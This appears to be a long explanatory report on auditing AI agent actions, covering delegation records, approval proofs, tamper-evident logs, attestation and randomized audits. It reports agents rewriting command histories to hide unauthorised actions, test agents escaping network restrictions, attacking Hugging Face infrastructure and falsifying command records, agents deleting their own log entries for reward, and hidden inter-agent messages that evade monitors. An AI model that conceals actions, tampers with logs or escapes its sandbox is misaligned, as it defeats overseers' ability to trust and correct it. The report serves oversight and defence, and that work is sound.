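Short-lived credentials protect against theft, but they leave less for auditors to examine later. Kasselman and colleagues also advise services to log an identifier or hash of an access token instead of the token, which someone could steal from the log. The auditor then needs the authorization server's records to find out what the token permitted. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) points out that the steps of an authorised call produce only temporary proofs, and that the decision to authorise it leaves no lasting signed record.

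### One task, two agents and an outside service

Suppose a user at the firm asks agent A, the document agent, for a German translation of a contract. Agent A passes the job to agent B, which also belongs to the firm, and agent B sends the contract to an outside translation service. Under Kasselman and colleagues' scheme, the authority could travel as follows:

1. Agent A sends the user to the firm's authorization server, typically in a web browser. The user signs in there and approves access to the contract and the translation service.
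2. The server returns a code. Agent A authenticates with its own credential and exchanges the code for an access token, a file that names agent A as the client and the user as the person it acts for.
3. Agent A obtains a token for agent B and presents it along with the job.
4. Agent B exchanges this token for a statement that the translation service's own authorization server accepts. That server then issues a token for the service.
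5. Agent B sends the contract and the new token to the service, which checks the token before it starts work.

The person and the agent authenticate separately in steps 1 and 2, so they remain distinguishable, which they would not be if they shared an account. An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without a person's approval. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the token was valid and how the agent got it.

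To trace the translation back to the user, the auditor needs a record of each link:

| Link | Record | Usual writer | What the auditor cannot show without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to agent A | The approved grant | The firm's authorization server | That the user authorised the task |
| Agent A to agent B | The token for agent B and the text of the job | The firm's authorization server and agent B | That agent B was working for agent A, and on what instructions |
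| Agent B to the service | The exchange and the new token | Both authorization servers | That the authority used at the service came from the firm |
| Service to its effect | The contract received and the work done | The translation service | That the service carried out the request |

Any missing record breaks the chain, but the link between the two agents is especially easy to lose. The final token may name agent B as the client and the user as the person it acts for, without mentioning agent A. If the handover record is missing, the auditor knows that the user authorised agent A and that agent B later acted in the user's name, but not whether agent B received its authority from agent A or from a separate request by the user.

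An auditing architecture submitted to the IETF in May 2026 identifies this as a general weakness of existing audit systems, which often capture isolated events and do not consistently record who delegated to whom. Otsuka and colleagues likewise find that OAuth, the permission standard behind this scheme, handles a single handover well, but that no deployed standard exists for verifying a chain of handovers.

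If agent B skipped the exchange and forwarded the token it had received from agent A, the log might attribute agent B's action to agent A. Kasselman and colleagues warn against tools forwarding tokens this way because it makes theft easier.

Tokens also do not record the task itself. Users typically describe a task in ordinary language, and Kasselman and colleagues leave open how software should translate that description into permissions. The token may show that agent B was allowed to send the contract to the translation service, but not whether agent A told it to send the whole contract or only one page. To find out, the auditor needs the text of the instructions.

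Each agent in the chain should also pass on less authority than it received, or at least no more. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can enforce that upper limit, but it cannot ensure that the original permissions suited the task, particularly if a model chose them.

Withdrawing authority is more complicated when several users share an agent. The survey describes a system called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. If the user withdraws the translation request at 10:00 and agent B contacts the service at 10:05, agent B may have used authority from another user's request. To find out, the auditor would need a record of which chains were valid at 10:05, because current permissions would not show this.

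### The audit fields in the IETF draft

Kasselman and colleagues require durable audit logs in which any tampering is detectable. The minimum fields, which AIMS also has, are:

- the authenticated identifier of the agent
- the user or system for which it acts, if there is one
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorization decision
- the time and an identifier that links the request to other records
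- any assessment of the agent's condition or risk that influenced the decision
- any withdrawal of authority or other corrective step, with its cause

These fields would have helped with the fourth email, because the gateway could have logged the agent separately from the account. They are less helpful for the translation, because the draft's definition of a system includes another agent. An entry about agent B could therefore name either the user or agent A as the party it acts for, and the list does not require both. Kasselman and colleagues recommend, but do not require, that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain.

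The list also omits the action's arguments, such as which contract agent B sent.

Munoz proposes a signed record called a permit to fill part of this gap. Before a request goes out, the permit's issuer signs the decision together with a hash of the request's contents. A second record contains a hash of what the software then sent, so an auditor can compare the two. When one agent hands work to another, the second permit can refer to the first, and the auditor can check that the second permit's authority is no broader than the first's.

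Munoz works for Keel, whose software is the reference implementation. At the time of the July draft, that software did not yet fill in the field for the person or system an agent acts for. An auditor of the translation would therefore need another source for the user's name. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could forge permits.

### Why a confirmation is not a grant

Many agents ask for confirmation in their own interface before they do something risky. Kasselman and colleagues write that these confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and AIMS keeps this wording. The agent must link the confirmation to a grant from the authorization server.

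The authorization server can ask the user for approval through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, and record whether the user approves or refuses. A faulty or compromised agent could write "user confirmed" in its own log without asking anybody, but it could not create the server's entry. Zhao compares this to a common payment control in which one person approves a payment, another makes it, and the approval is recorded separately.

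Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the phone protocol they suggest is a poor fit for approvals needed partway through a task, and that this may require further design work. A firm can still build its own link between the two steps, but an auditor would have to check how it works.

### Zhao's proof about approvals

Zhao proves that an auditor can never support a claim that a person approved an action if no independent record ties the approval to what the agent did. The proof applies to policies that, like P-7, require a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect.

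It relies on a simplified model in which the agent and the team that runs it write their own records, and may leave out actions but never invent them. An independent writer, such as the authorization server, accurately records what passes through it, and the agent's team cannot alter those records. The auditor follows a sound rule, which returns "supported" only if the claim is true and "contradicted" only if it is false.

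The first step is a lemma about two possible histories that leave the auditor identical records. Suppose the claim is true in one history and false in the other. Because the records are identical, the rule must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable".

Now suppose that the independent records do not show the required approval for one of the agent's actions. There are two cases:

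1. The claim is false. A sound rule cannot return "supported".
2. The claim is true, so somebody did approve the action. Imagine a second history in which nobody approved it and everything else was the same. The independent records can stay the same, because they did not show the approval in the first place. The agent's log can also stay the same, because the model rules out invented actions but not invented confirmations. By the lemma, the verdict must be "undecidable".

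The result also applies if the independent record leaves out one important argument. Suppose the authorization server recorded that Alvarez approved an email to the outside lawyer, but not which attachment Alvarez approved. The server's entry would be the same whether Alvarez approved the file that the agent sent or a different one, so it cannot support a claim that Alvarez approved the file sent.

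An auditor must have the evidence identified in the proof, but it may not be enough. For example, the model assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from its owner. If a colleague used Alvarez's unlocked computer, the server would record an approval that Alvarez never gave. Kasselman and colleagues recommend sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as passkeys, but these cannot rule out someone else using an unlocked computer.

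Software that ties approvals to exact arguments already exists for payments. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's approval is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction by a hash. An agent might still use the same mandate twice. *Provable Authority* cites an extension by Lan and colleagues that makes each mandate valid only once. An auditor of payments would therefore need records of both the approval and each use.

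### Approving a batch of actions

Having a person approve every action separately through the authorization server would be a natural response to the proof, but it has two problems. People may start to approve requests without thinking, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that an approval system that waits for a person cannot keep up with agents working at full speed.

Zhao's alternative, a grant for a limited batch, can be audited one action at a time. Suppose Alvarez approves a grant to send 12 documents to the outside lawyer. The grant lists the lawyer's email address and the hash of each document. For each email, the auditor checks whether the recipient matches, the attachment's hash is on the list, and the grant was valid when the agent sent the email. If the agent sends a thirteenth document, or sends one of the 12 to a newspaper, that email falls outside the grant.

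This works only if the scope is narrow. A grant to send any document to anyone would cover every email, so the auditor would learn very little from finding that the agent had complied. P-7 rules out such a grant by requiring it to specify the recipient and the attachment's hash.

Batches also have to be prepared in advance. If an agent writes a new document during its task, the earlier grant cannot contain that document's hash, so the agent has to stop and ask again. Zhao does not test whether people read a list of 12 documents more carefully than 12 separate requests.

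### When agents belong to different organisations

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, examine what happens when agents interact across organisational boundaries. Their framework, written for the Australian government, has three tiers:

- **Singular governance:** one organisation governs all the agents.
- **Federated governance:** several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules.
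- **Open environments:** agents use public infrastructure with no central authority over them.

Reid and colleagues designed the tiers for managing risk, but the tiers also affect which records an auditor can get. If agents A and B both belong to the firm, its management can order both teams to keep logs and hand them over. If agent B belongs to a partner, access to its logs depends on what the two companies agreed beforehand. If agent A found agent B on the open internet, the firm may not know who runs agent B.

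A complete chain of authority may not explain a harm that arises from several agents' combined behaviour. Suppose two shops each let an agent set prices within an approved range, and each agent raises its prices whenever the other does. Prices soon reach the top of both ranges. Every change is authorised, and neither agent's instructions mention cooperating with a competitor. An auditor who checked only one shop would find that its agent had followed the rules.

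Reid and colleagues warn that failures of this kind can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. They also describe agents that could evade monitoring by hiding messages to each other in ordinary text. An auditor might then have every message between two agents and still miss their coordination.

Some harmful combinations of actions are easier to detect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents, which keeps a history of each session and rejects prohibited combinations. But somebody has to identify those combinations beforehand, and a combination spread across two companies' agents may not appear in either company's history.

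In the pricing example, an auditor with both shops' logs could put the changes on one timeline and show that each agent had responded to the other. This would help explain the rise in prices, but not determine how to divide responsibility among the shops, the agents' developers and the companies that supplied the models. Zhao leaves responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU AI Act, for example, does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds the authority it received. Even a rule for that would not settle the pricing case, because neither agent exceeded its authority.

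## Can a log be protected from the people who keep it?

When the complaint about the email of 6 March arrived, the agent's log was on the firm's own servers. An employee could have deleted the entry for the email or added the number of a grant that never existed. Cryptography can't stop people from changing files on their own machines. It can make changes detectable, but only to someone who holds evidence that the log's keeper can't alter.

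### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the agent's log for one task has three entries. The four-character hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the folder | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Sent an email to the press address | 3fa1 | 9c4e |
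| 3 | Told the user that the task was complete | 9c4e | 71d8 |

The hash in the last column covers both the entry's content and the previous hash. If someone edits entry 2 to replace the press address with the outside lawyer's, the entry's hash changes to b206, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, 9c4e. An auditor who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch and know that somebody has changed the log.

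The keeper of the log can repair this by rewriting the rest of the chain. They put b206 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 from 71d8 to e55a. There is no fourth entry to update, so the chain is now consistent. A longer log would have more hashes to recompute, but a computer can do that in moments.

An auditor cannot detect the change from the rewritten log alone, but one who saved the final hash, 71d8, on 6 March can see that it is now e55a. A saved hash like this is a checkpoint, and it commits the keeper to every entry up to that point.

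A chain is weakest at its end. If someone deletes the last of three entries, the first two still fit together. This is why Shaw's logs passed their integrity checks after a crash destroyed the newest entries.

### Signatures and timestamps

If the software that writes the log also signs each entry, someone who can edit the file but doesn't have the signing key can no longer rewrite the chain. This protects the log from the agent and most intruders, but not from an operator that holds the key, because the operator can sign the rewritten entries too. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) adds that a valid signature shows which key produced a record, but not what software was using the key.

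A signature makes it harder for an operator to deny an earlier version of the log. If a client received a signed copy in March and the operator produces a different signed copy in April, the client can prove that the operator signed both.

A trusted timestamp helps establish when a version existed. The firm sends the final hash of its log to a timestamp authority, an outside service that adds the time and signs the result. The authority never sees the log. If the firm got a stamp for 71d8 on the evening of 6 March, it could not later get one with that date for e55a. But it could have prepared both versions that evening, had both stamped, and waited to see which one it needed.

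### Merkle logs and outside witnesses

To check one entry of a hash chain against a checkpoint, an auditor needs the other entries or their hashes, possibly millions of them. A Merkle log makes this quicker by arranging the hashes in a tree. For a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally one, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

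Two kinds of proof make these logs useful to auditors:

- **Inclusion proof:** this shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the keeper supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with these three hashes in order, and compares the outcome with the root. A log with a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.
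- **Consistency proof:** this shows that a log has only grown since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The keeper supplies the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. If the old root and this hash together produce the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

The auditor can check either proof without reading anyone else's data. However, the keeper could maintain two versions of the log, each with its own root and valid proofs, and show one to a client and the other to a regulator. Engineers call this a fork. The client and the regulator can detect it only by comparing their roots.

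Outside witnesses solve this problem if they all receive the same roots. A witness checks that each new root is consistent with the last one, stores it, and gives it to anyone who asks. The operator would then need the witness's help to rewrite the log. The witness could be a client, an auditor, a public log or a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Some products already let customers verify records that a supplier keeps, such as the open-source hash-chained log described in *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026). As with any hash chain, a customer who has kept a checkpoint can detect far more tampering than one who has not.

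Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested which protection exposes which kind of tampering. They altered a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, including the last two entries, and checked whether their software detected it:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Merkle tree added | Roots on a blockchain added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
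| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With ordinary logging, the software detected none of these attacks. The hash chain missed only changes to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose them. The Merkle tree detected these changes too, because the recorder had already stored the hash of every entry when it completed the batch. None of the tests produced false alarms.

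The 90% and 100% rates for a hash chain apply when someone alters an entry but leaves the later hashes unchanged. If the log's keeper recomputes all the later hashes, the situation is closer to the one in the last row, where only an outside copy of the root helped.

### The design and cost of Agent Flight Recorder

The recorder captures each tool call as it happens. Its record has eight parts: the proposed action, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources the agent had used, the versions of the software, and who delegated the task. It omits the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may not allow operators to log it.

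The recorder can encrypt the full contents of each event and store them separately, so that the hash chain and the Merkle tree contain only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. Each event has its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. After every 100 events, the recorder computes the batch's Merkle root, hashes it together with the previous batch's posted hash, and posts the resulting 32-byte hash to a public blockchain. If someone later deletes a whole batch, the hash recomputed for the next batch will not match the posted one.

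In tests with simulated events, recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the system "adds" about 48 microseconds, but that is the total time, which is about 27 microseconds more than ordinary logging takes. Both figures are negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to complete a batch and sign a blockchain transaction. In real use, it could do this in the background.

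Posting to the blockchain costs more if the operator does it often. The table shows the cost for 100,000 events, assuming one event per second. It compares Ethereum, a large public blockchain, with a cheaper network built on top of it:

| Events per batch | Time between checkpoints | Cheaper network | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
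| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

These are projections from 100 transactions on a test network, with assumed fees and currency prices. The time between checkpoints matters because someone who takes over the machine can still rewrite events logged since the last checkpoint. They can also write false entries after the takeover. An operator could lengthen the gap between checkpoints by delaying them, so someone outside has to check that they arrive on time.

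The detailed records also made searches more precise. In a simulated attack, the researchers searched an ordinary log for the policy check on a destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the recorder's policy field returned only the correct match. The researchers planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves, so investigators of a real incident may see a smaller benefit.

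A blockchain may be more than most operators need. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare it with signed hashes, timestamp authorities and transparency logs, which are public Merkle logs run by a particular organisation. If the two sides already agree on an auditor, a timestamp authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is most useful when they haven't agreed beforehand whom to trust, for example when one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result causes harm. The researchers tested only their own system, so this comparison is based on analysis.

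Even then, an auditor has to know which blockchain address belongs to the recorder. Otherwise an operator could run two recorders and reveal only the one with the better record. The operator also has to store the full log safely, because the blockchain holds only hashes. If the log is lost, the checkpoint proves that it existed but not what it contained.

For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider it sufficient to keep a hash chain in write-once storage, where nobody can change or delete a file for a set period. An outside auditor should be more cautious. *Building Verifiable AI Agent Audit Logs With Signed, Hash-Chained Record* (2026) points out that the operator still owns the storage and decides what goes in. The operator could store a false log, and the storage would preserve it. A witness doesn't prevent this, since it only stores the root of whatever log the operator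 submits.

### Proving which software wrote the log

All of these techniques protect an entry after the software has written it. An operator could instead modify the harness so that it writes false entries from the start. Remote attestation makes this harder, because it lets somebody elsewhere check which software a machine was running. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The machine measures its code. Before each piece of software starts, the machine computes its hash and adds it to a register in a security chip. The chip combines each new hash with the register's old value, much like a hash chain, so the final value depends on exactly what the machine loaded and in what order.
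2. The recording software creates a signing key that only it can use. The hardware includes the matching public key in its report, which binds the key to the measured code.
3. The party checking the machine sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use. It prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements, the public key and the nonce. It signs with its own key, which the manufacturer vouches for.
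5. The recording software uses its key to sign each log entry.

Ghanem and Al-Bander describe the checks an auditor then makes. The auditor compares the measurements in the report with the published values for the agent's code and configuration, and confirms that the signing key belongs to that report. For every record that matters, the auditor checks the signature and the inclusion proof against a root that an outside witness holds. The auditor also checks the consistency proofs between roots, then repeats all these checks with different software in case the first software has a fault.

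The published values are useful only if somebody has examined the code behind them. Otherwise, a match shows only that the machine ran the program the operator had announced, and that program might be faulty.

AVERI, an auditing institute, and Google used attestation in a pilot audit of Google's model Gemini in August 2026. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI could test the model on questions Google never saw, without access to the model's weights. However, Google remained part of the chain of trust. The pilot tested a model rather than auditing an agent's past actions, but an agent audit could have the same weakness if the operator or provider also runs the attested machine.

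### Joining attestation to an agent's records

Sokolov proposes linking attestation to records of individual actions. He compares an agent's signed log to a logbook that an aircraft's crew write themselves, and attestation to a flight recorder sealed by the manufacturer. The log records what the agent did and who authorised it, while attestation shows whether the machine was in the state the operator claims.

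To tie the recorded outcome of an action to the security chip's signed report, the software hashes the outcome and combines the hash with a fresh nonce. The chip includes the result in the report it signs. If an operator later substitutes a different outcome, it will not match the report.

The proposal follows RATS, an IETF architecture that separates three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the measurements. The verifier compares them with the expected values, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to make a decision. If the operator's software filled all three roles, the result would still be a self-report.

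Sokolov tried the scheme on a software imitation of a security chip, with an invented agent record and a simple program as the verifier. There were four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected software and a fresh nonce | "Attested" |
| A different value for the model's measurement | "Contested" |
| An old report in reply to a new nonce | "Expired" |
| A forged outcome with a genuine report | Rejected |

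A separate verdict covers whether the action was authorised. An auditor would be especially interested in an action that is both authorised and "contested", because the log looks fine but the hardware's report contradicts the operator's account of the machine.

The experiment shows that the components work together, but it is weak evidence that they would resist tampering by a real operator. It imitated the chip in software, which gives none of a real chip's physical protection, and it used a placeholder for the model's measurement rather than a hash of real weights. Sokolov did not measure how much time or storage the system needed. In Jin and colleagues' attested guardrail system, each signed statement took around 2,000 times as long as Agent Flight Recorder typically takes to record an event.

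Auditing past actions is also difficult because an auditor who arrives in April cannot send a nonce to a machine as it was on 6 March. Sokolov therefore wants each record to refer to an attestation that was fresh when the agent acted. This would require either trustworthy timestamps or someone other than the operator to send nonces while the agent works.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence from 0 to 3 by asking who could have altered it without an auditor noticing:

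| Grade | Evidence | Tampering that remains undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | Any change, including by the agent |
| 1 | Logs that the operator or provider controls | Changes by the operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records in a Merkle log, with roots that an outside witness holds | False records that the operator or provider wrote before the log committed to them |
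| 3 | Records made by attested software | A compromise of the protected hardware or its keys |

Each grade exposes everything the grade below it does, and more. Attested records reach grade 3 only if they also pass the signature, inclusion and consistency checks. Proofs that a particular model produced a reply could also qualify for grade 3 once they become practical.

Nian and colleagues' scale puts signed entries at its highest level. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale is stricter and gives the same signed log only a grade of 1 if the operator holds the signing key and no outsider has a checkpoint.

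An audit opinion gets the grade of the weakest record it depends on. Suppose the firm's mail gateway produced grade 3 records, but the evidence that Alvarez approved an email came from an ordinary log on the firm's authorization server. A conclusion that the email complied with P-7 would depend on both records, so it would get grade 1. The firm would gain little by improving the gateway further before it protected the server's log.

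Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the grades with an invented agent that compares invoices with orders and flags discrepancies. In one scenario, an operator deletes a warning from the agent's log. With grade 1 evidence, not even an auditor appointed by a regulator can detect the deletion from the log. At grade 2, the rewritten log fails an inclusion or consistency check.

They also calculated detection rates for this scenario and three others, using assumed probabilities rather than measurements. Grade 3 evidence did no better than grade 2 in any of the four. When they added a fifth scenario, in which someone invents records before committing them to the log, only grade 3 evidence could expose the invented records. An operator deciding whether to pay for attestation therefore has to consider how likely anyone is to question the software that writes its records. Even grade 3 evidence does not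 guarantee that the records are complete.

### Would more frequent audits help?

Auditing more often to compensate for undetectable tampering may have mixed results. Gans and Holden (2026) show why in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a theoretical working paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They prove what would happen in a model of an agent that responds to incentives, but do not measure how often real agents hide their actions.

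In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action. If it chooses the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to spend hiding it, for example by rewriting its command history. The provider audits at random and sets the penalty for a detected violation. It can build this penalty into the objective that the agent learns in training.

More frequent audits deter some agents from breaking the rules. The agents that still break them have more reason to hide it, so the chance of catching any one of them can fall. If an auditor finds fewer violations after auditing more often, agents may be breaking the rules less or hiding it better.

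Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model if three conditions hold:

- evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it
- the agent cannot learn before acting whether an audit will take place
- the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary, rather than only withholding the reward for the task

An example with invented numbers shows why audits depend on surviving evidence. Suppose an unauthorised action is worth 10 to the agent, the penalty is 1,000, and an audit would detect the action half the time even after the agent had done its best to hide it. If the provider audits 3% of runs, the expected penalty is 15, which is more than the action is worth. Now suppose the agent can erase all the evidence, but doing so reduces its gain by 4. It still gains 6, however often the provider audits and however large the penalty is.

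If the agent can spend resources to find out whether an audit is coming, larger penalties can no longer fully replace frequent audits, and the audit rate must stay above some minimum however large the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable to this kind of spying.

When evidence can disappear, the provider has to make violations, or hiding them, less attractive. One option is to give the agent credit for stopping when it cannot complete a task legitimately. If stopping earns nothing and the only penalty is losing the task's reward, trying something unauthorised cannot leave the agent worse off. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of how agents learn from penalties. After the penalty, honest work became dominant on solvable tasks and hidden cheating on unsolvable ones. Honest reports that a task was unsolvable prevailed only if the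 reward for them was high enough, which in the model's units meant 0.87 with one monitor and 0.70 with three independent ones.

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents expected a check on whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, and looked for ways to defeat it, though the grading software never performed one. Some developed techniques for making a record of their commands show actions they had not taken.

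In this case, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it. Gans and Holden conclude that the other two conditions were not met. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, which could take away no more than the credit for the task. The grading method was also fixed in advance, so the agents could benefit from investigating it.

The paper is about an agent that hides its actions from its provider, not a firm that hides them from an outside auditor. Unlike a provider, which can choose the penalties in an agent's training objective, a client or regulator cannot choose what a firm cares about, and a firm can only pay so much in fines. Surviving evidence is therefore probably even more important in an outside audit. If the firm can easily rewrite the only log, random inspections may do little to deter it. If a client saves a checkpoint of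 the log every day, the firm has much less opportunity to alter past entries.

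## How can an auditor tell what a log leaves out or invents?

Suppose the document agent sends three emails with attachments in one day, and only two of them have grants. The agent's log omits the email without a grant, so an auditor who reads it finds nothing wrong. The log would look the same if the agent had sent only the other two.

Zhao describes a case like this in which the same records fit two possible histories. The claim that every email had a grant is true in only one of them, so the auditor's only sound verdict is "undecidable", by the lemma behind the proof about approvals.

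However long the log is, the agent could have sent one more email without a grant, and its team could have left that email out. If no independent record would look different, the auditor cannot rule this out. An auditor using only the team's own records can therefore never support a claim about every email, even if the log happens to be complete. This means that honest firms need an independent record too.

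Signing the log can show that its entries have not been altered, but not that it is complete. The third email has no entry, so the entries, their hashes and the signature are the same whether or not the agent sent it. So is any checkpoint of the log that an outsider holds.

The mail gateway's log helps because it contains the third email only if the agent sent it. If the email is there, the auditor can check whether the authorization server's log contains a grant for it.

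A log can omit actions without anyone being dishonest. In Shaw's crash tests, the log lost decisions but still passed its integrity check, and the losses were discovered only because the client program kept its own list of requests and answers. The agent itself may also cause omissions. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) cites a study in which agents deleted entries from their own logs when asked to, and did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

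Zhao's model assumes that the agent's team may leave actions out but never invents them. Real logs can contain both kinds of error, so an auditor has to look for both.

### Can an outsider check the records that agents keep today?

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log that accepts only additions, but the framework itself wrote the log. One of the three also computed a checksum over it. The other 13 had nothing comparable.

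A language model made these judgments from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and also found no framework that met the standard. The study's human reviewers checked other properties of the frameworks but not this one. Claude Code is missing from the list because its source code is not public.

The researchers then tested what a hash chain would add. They gave one to a coding harness called aider and made aider falsify its record in 28 runs. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In the other 14, it added a sentence the model had never written, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

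They also found a harness that omits content without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. The saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. The same happens when a call includes an unsupported argument. In 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, and the gaps affected 19 of the runs.

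These records contain nothing false and appear complete, but they omit calls that could matter to an auditor who wants to know what the agent tried to do. If one of the missing calls had been a forbidden email, the record would show only the acceptable call that the model sent next.

Of the 365 records that the researchers had not altered, 33 would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent. An auditor cannot tell from a record alone whether it is one of the 33.

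### What readers notice

A careful reader might still spot a false record from its contents. Dai and colleagues tested this with records from agents running on five coding harnesses. The agents attempted 14 tasks twice on each harness with each model tested there. Eight tasks recreated faults from production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were each used in 140 runs across all five harnesses, and GPT-5.5 was used in 84 runs on three of them.

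Three models and a panel of volunteers then read records from the Claude runs. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which the harness had written. They had to name the fault in the code, quote the evidence for their answers, and judge whether someone had altered the record.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations with support beyond the agent's own words | The reader's own estimate of that share | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
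|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 69% | 87% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 41% | 96% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 48% | 94% | 49% | 20% |
| People | 11 of 14 tasks | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

The records clearly helped the models find faults. With only the final code, none of the three models named the fault in more than 17% of runs. The rates in the table may be somewhat high, because three people who regraded a sample of the answers were stricter than the models that first graded them.

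The readers were much worse at judging how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own account. In one record, a tool's output confirmed that a test file was unchanged, which is some evidence of what happened. The agent then wrote that all checks had passed, which is only its own account. All three models overestimated their share of the stronger kind of evidence, by 18 to 55 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the exercise on the GPT-5.5 runs, Claude overestimated it by 30 points and DeepSeek by 47.

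Even the better kind of evidence was usually weak, because it included tool output the harness had saved. Only 16 to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness, all from the two items the researchers had supplied. Those items show what the fault was and how the code changed, but not what the agent did in between.

For the question about tampering, the researchers copied 115 records and removed, changed, or invented one message in each copy. Gemini flagged more of the altered copies than any other model did, but it also flagged 42% of the unaltered originals. If one record in 20 were altered, then at the rates in the table, about one in ten of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, compared with about one in three of those Claude flagged. An auditor using either model would spend most of their time on false alarms.

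The researchers improved their editing program over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably tell which of two copies had been altered. Crude tampering would be easier to notice. The panel members were volunteers who knew the researchers, and professional auditors might do better.

Readers were better at noticing additions than omissions. When the researchers asked whether aider's records were faithful, Claude flagged all 14 that contained an invented sentence about tests. Those records had no output from such tests, which gave Claude a reason to be suspicious. Claude flagged only 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, and it also flagged 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones, so neither model could reliably tell a record with an omission from an honest one.

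The wording of the question also affected Claude's answers. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

A skilful omission leaves no contradictions in a record. By Zhao's lemma, no reader could then distinguish the record from an honest one, not even newer models, which may well notice more contradictions.

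### Comparing two records in both directions

Dai and colleagues' remedy is an independent record that they call the ledger. It relies on the fact that any harness has to call a model and act on its surroundings, so software outside the harness can record both. The procedure is as follows:

1. All traffic between the harness and the model passes through a proxy, a program that forwards each message and saves a copy.
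2. Other software records every process that the harness starts and every file that changes. A later version also records whether each process reported success or failure when it ended.
3. A small program copies the harness's own record as it grows, which exposes any later edit.
4. After the run, a program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
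5. The program looks in the harness's record for each unit in the ledger. If one is missing, the harness omitted it.
6. The program looks in the ledger for each unit in the harness's record. If one has no match, the harness invented or changed it.

In the runs with the invented sentence, the ledger contained the model's reply and no later message from it, but the harness's record continued with a report that all the tests had passed. Step 6 found no match for this report and flagged it. In the runs with a missing reply, step 5 found the reply in the ledger but not in the harness's record. Together, the two comparisons found the falsehood in all 28 runs.

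An auditor of the email case would compare the agent's log with the gateway's log in the same way. With the ledger, the auditor could do this for everything the model wrote and read, including text that a mail gateway never handles.

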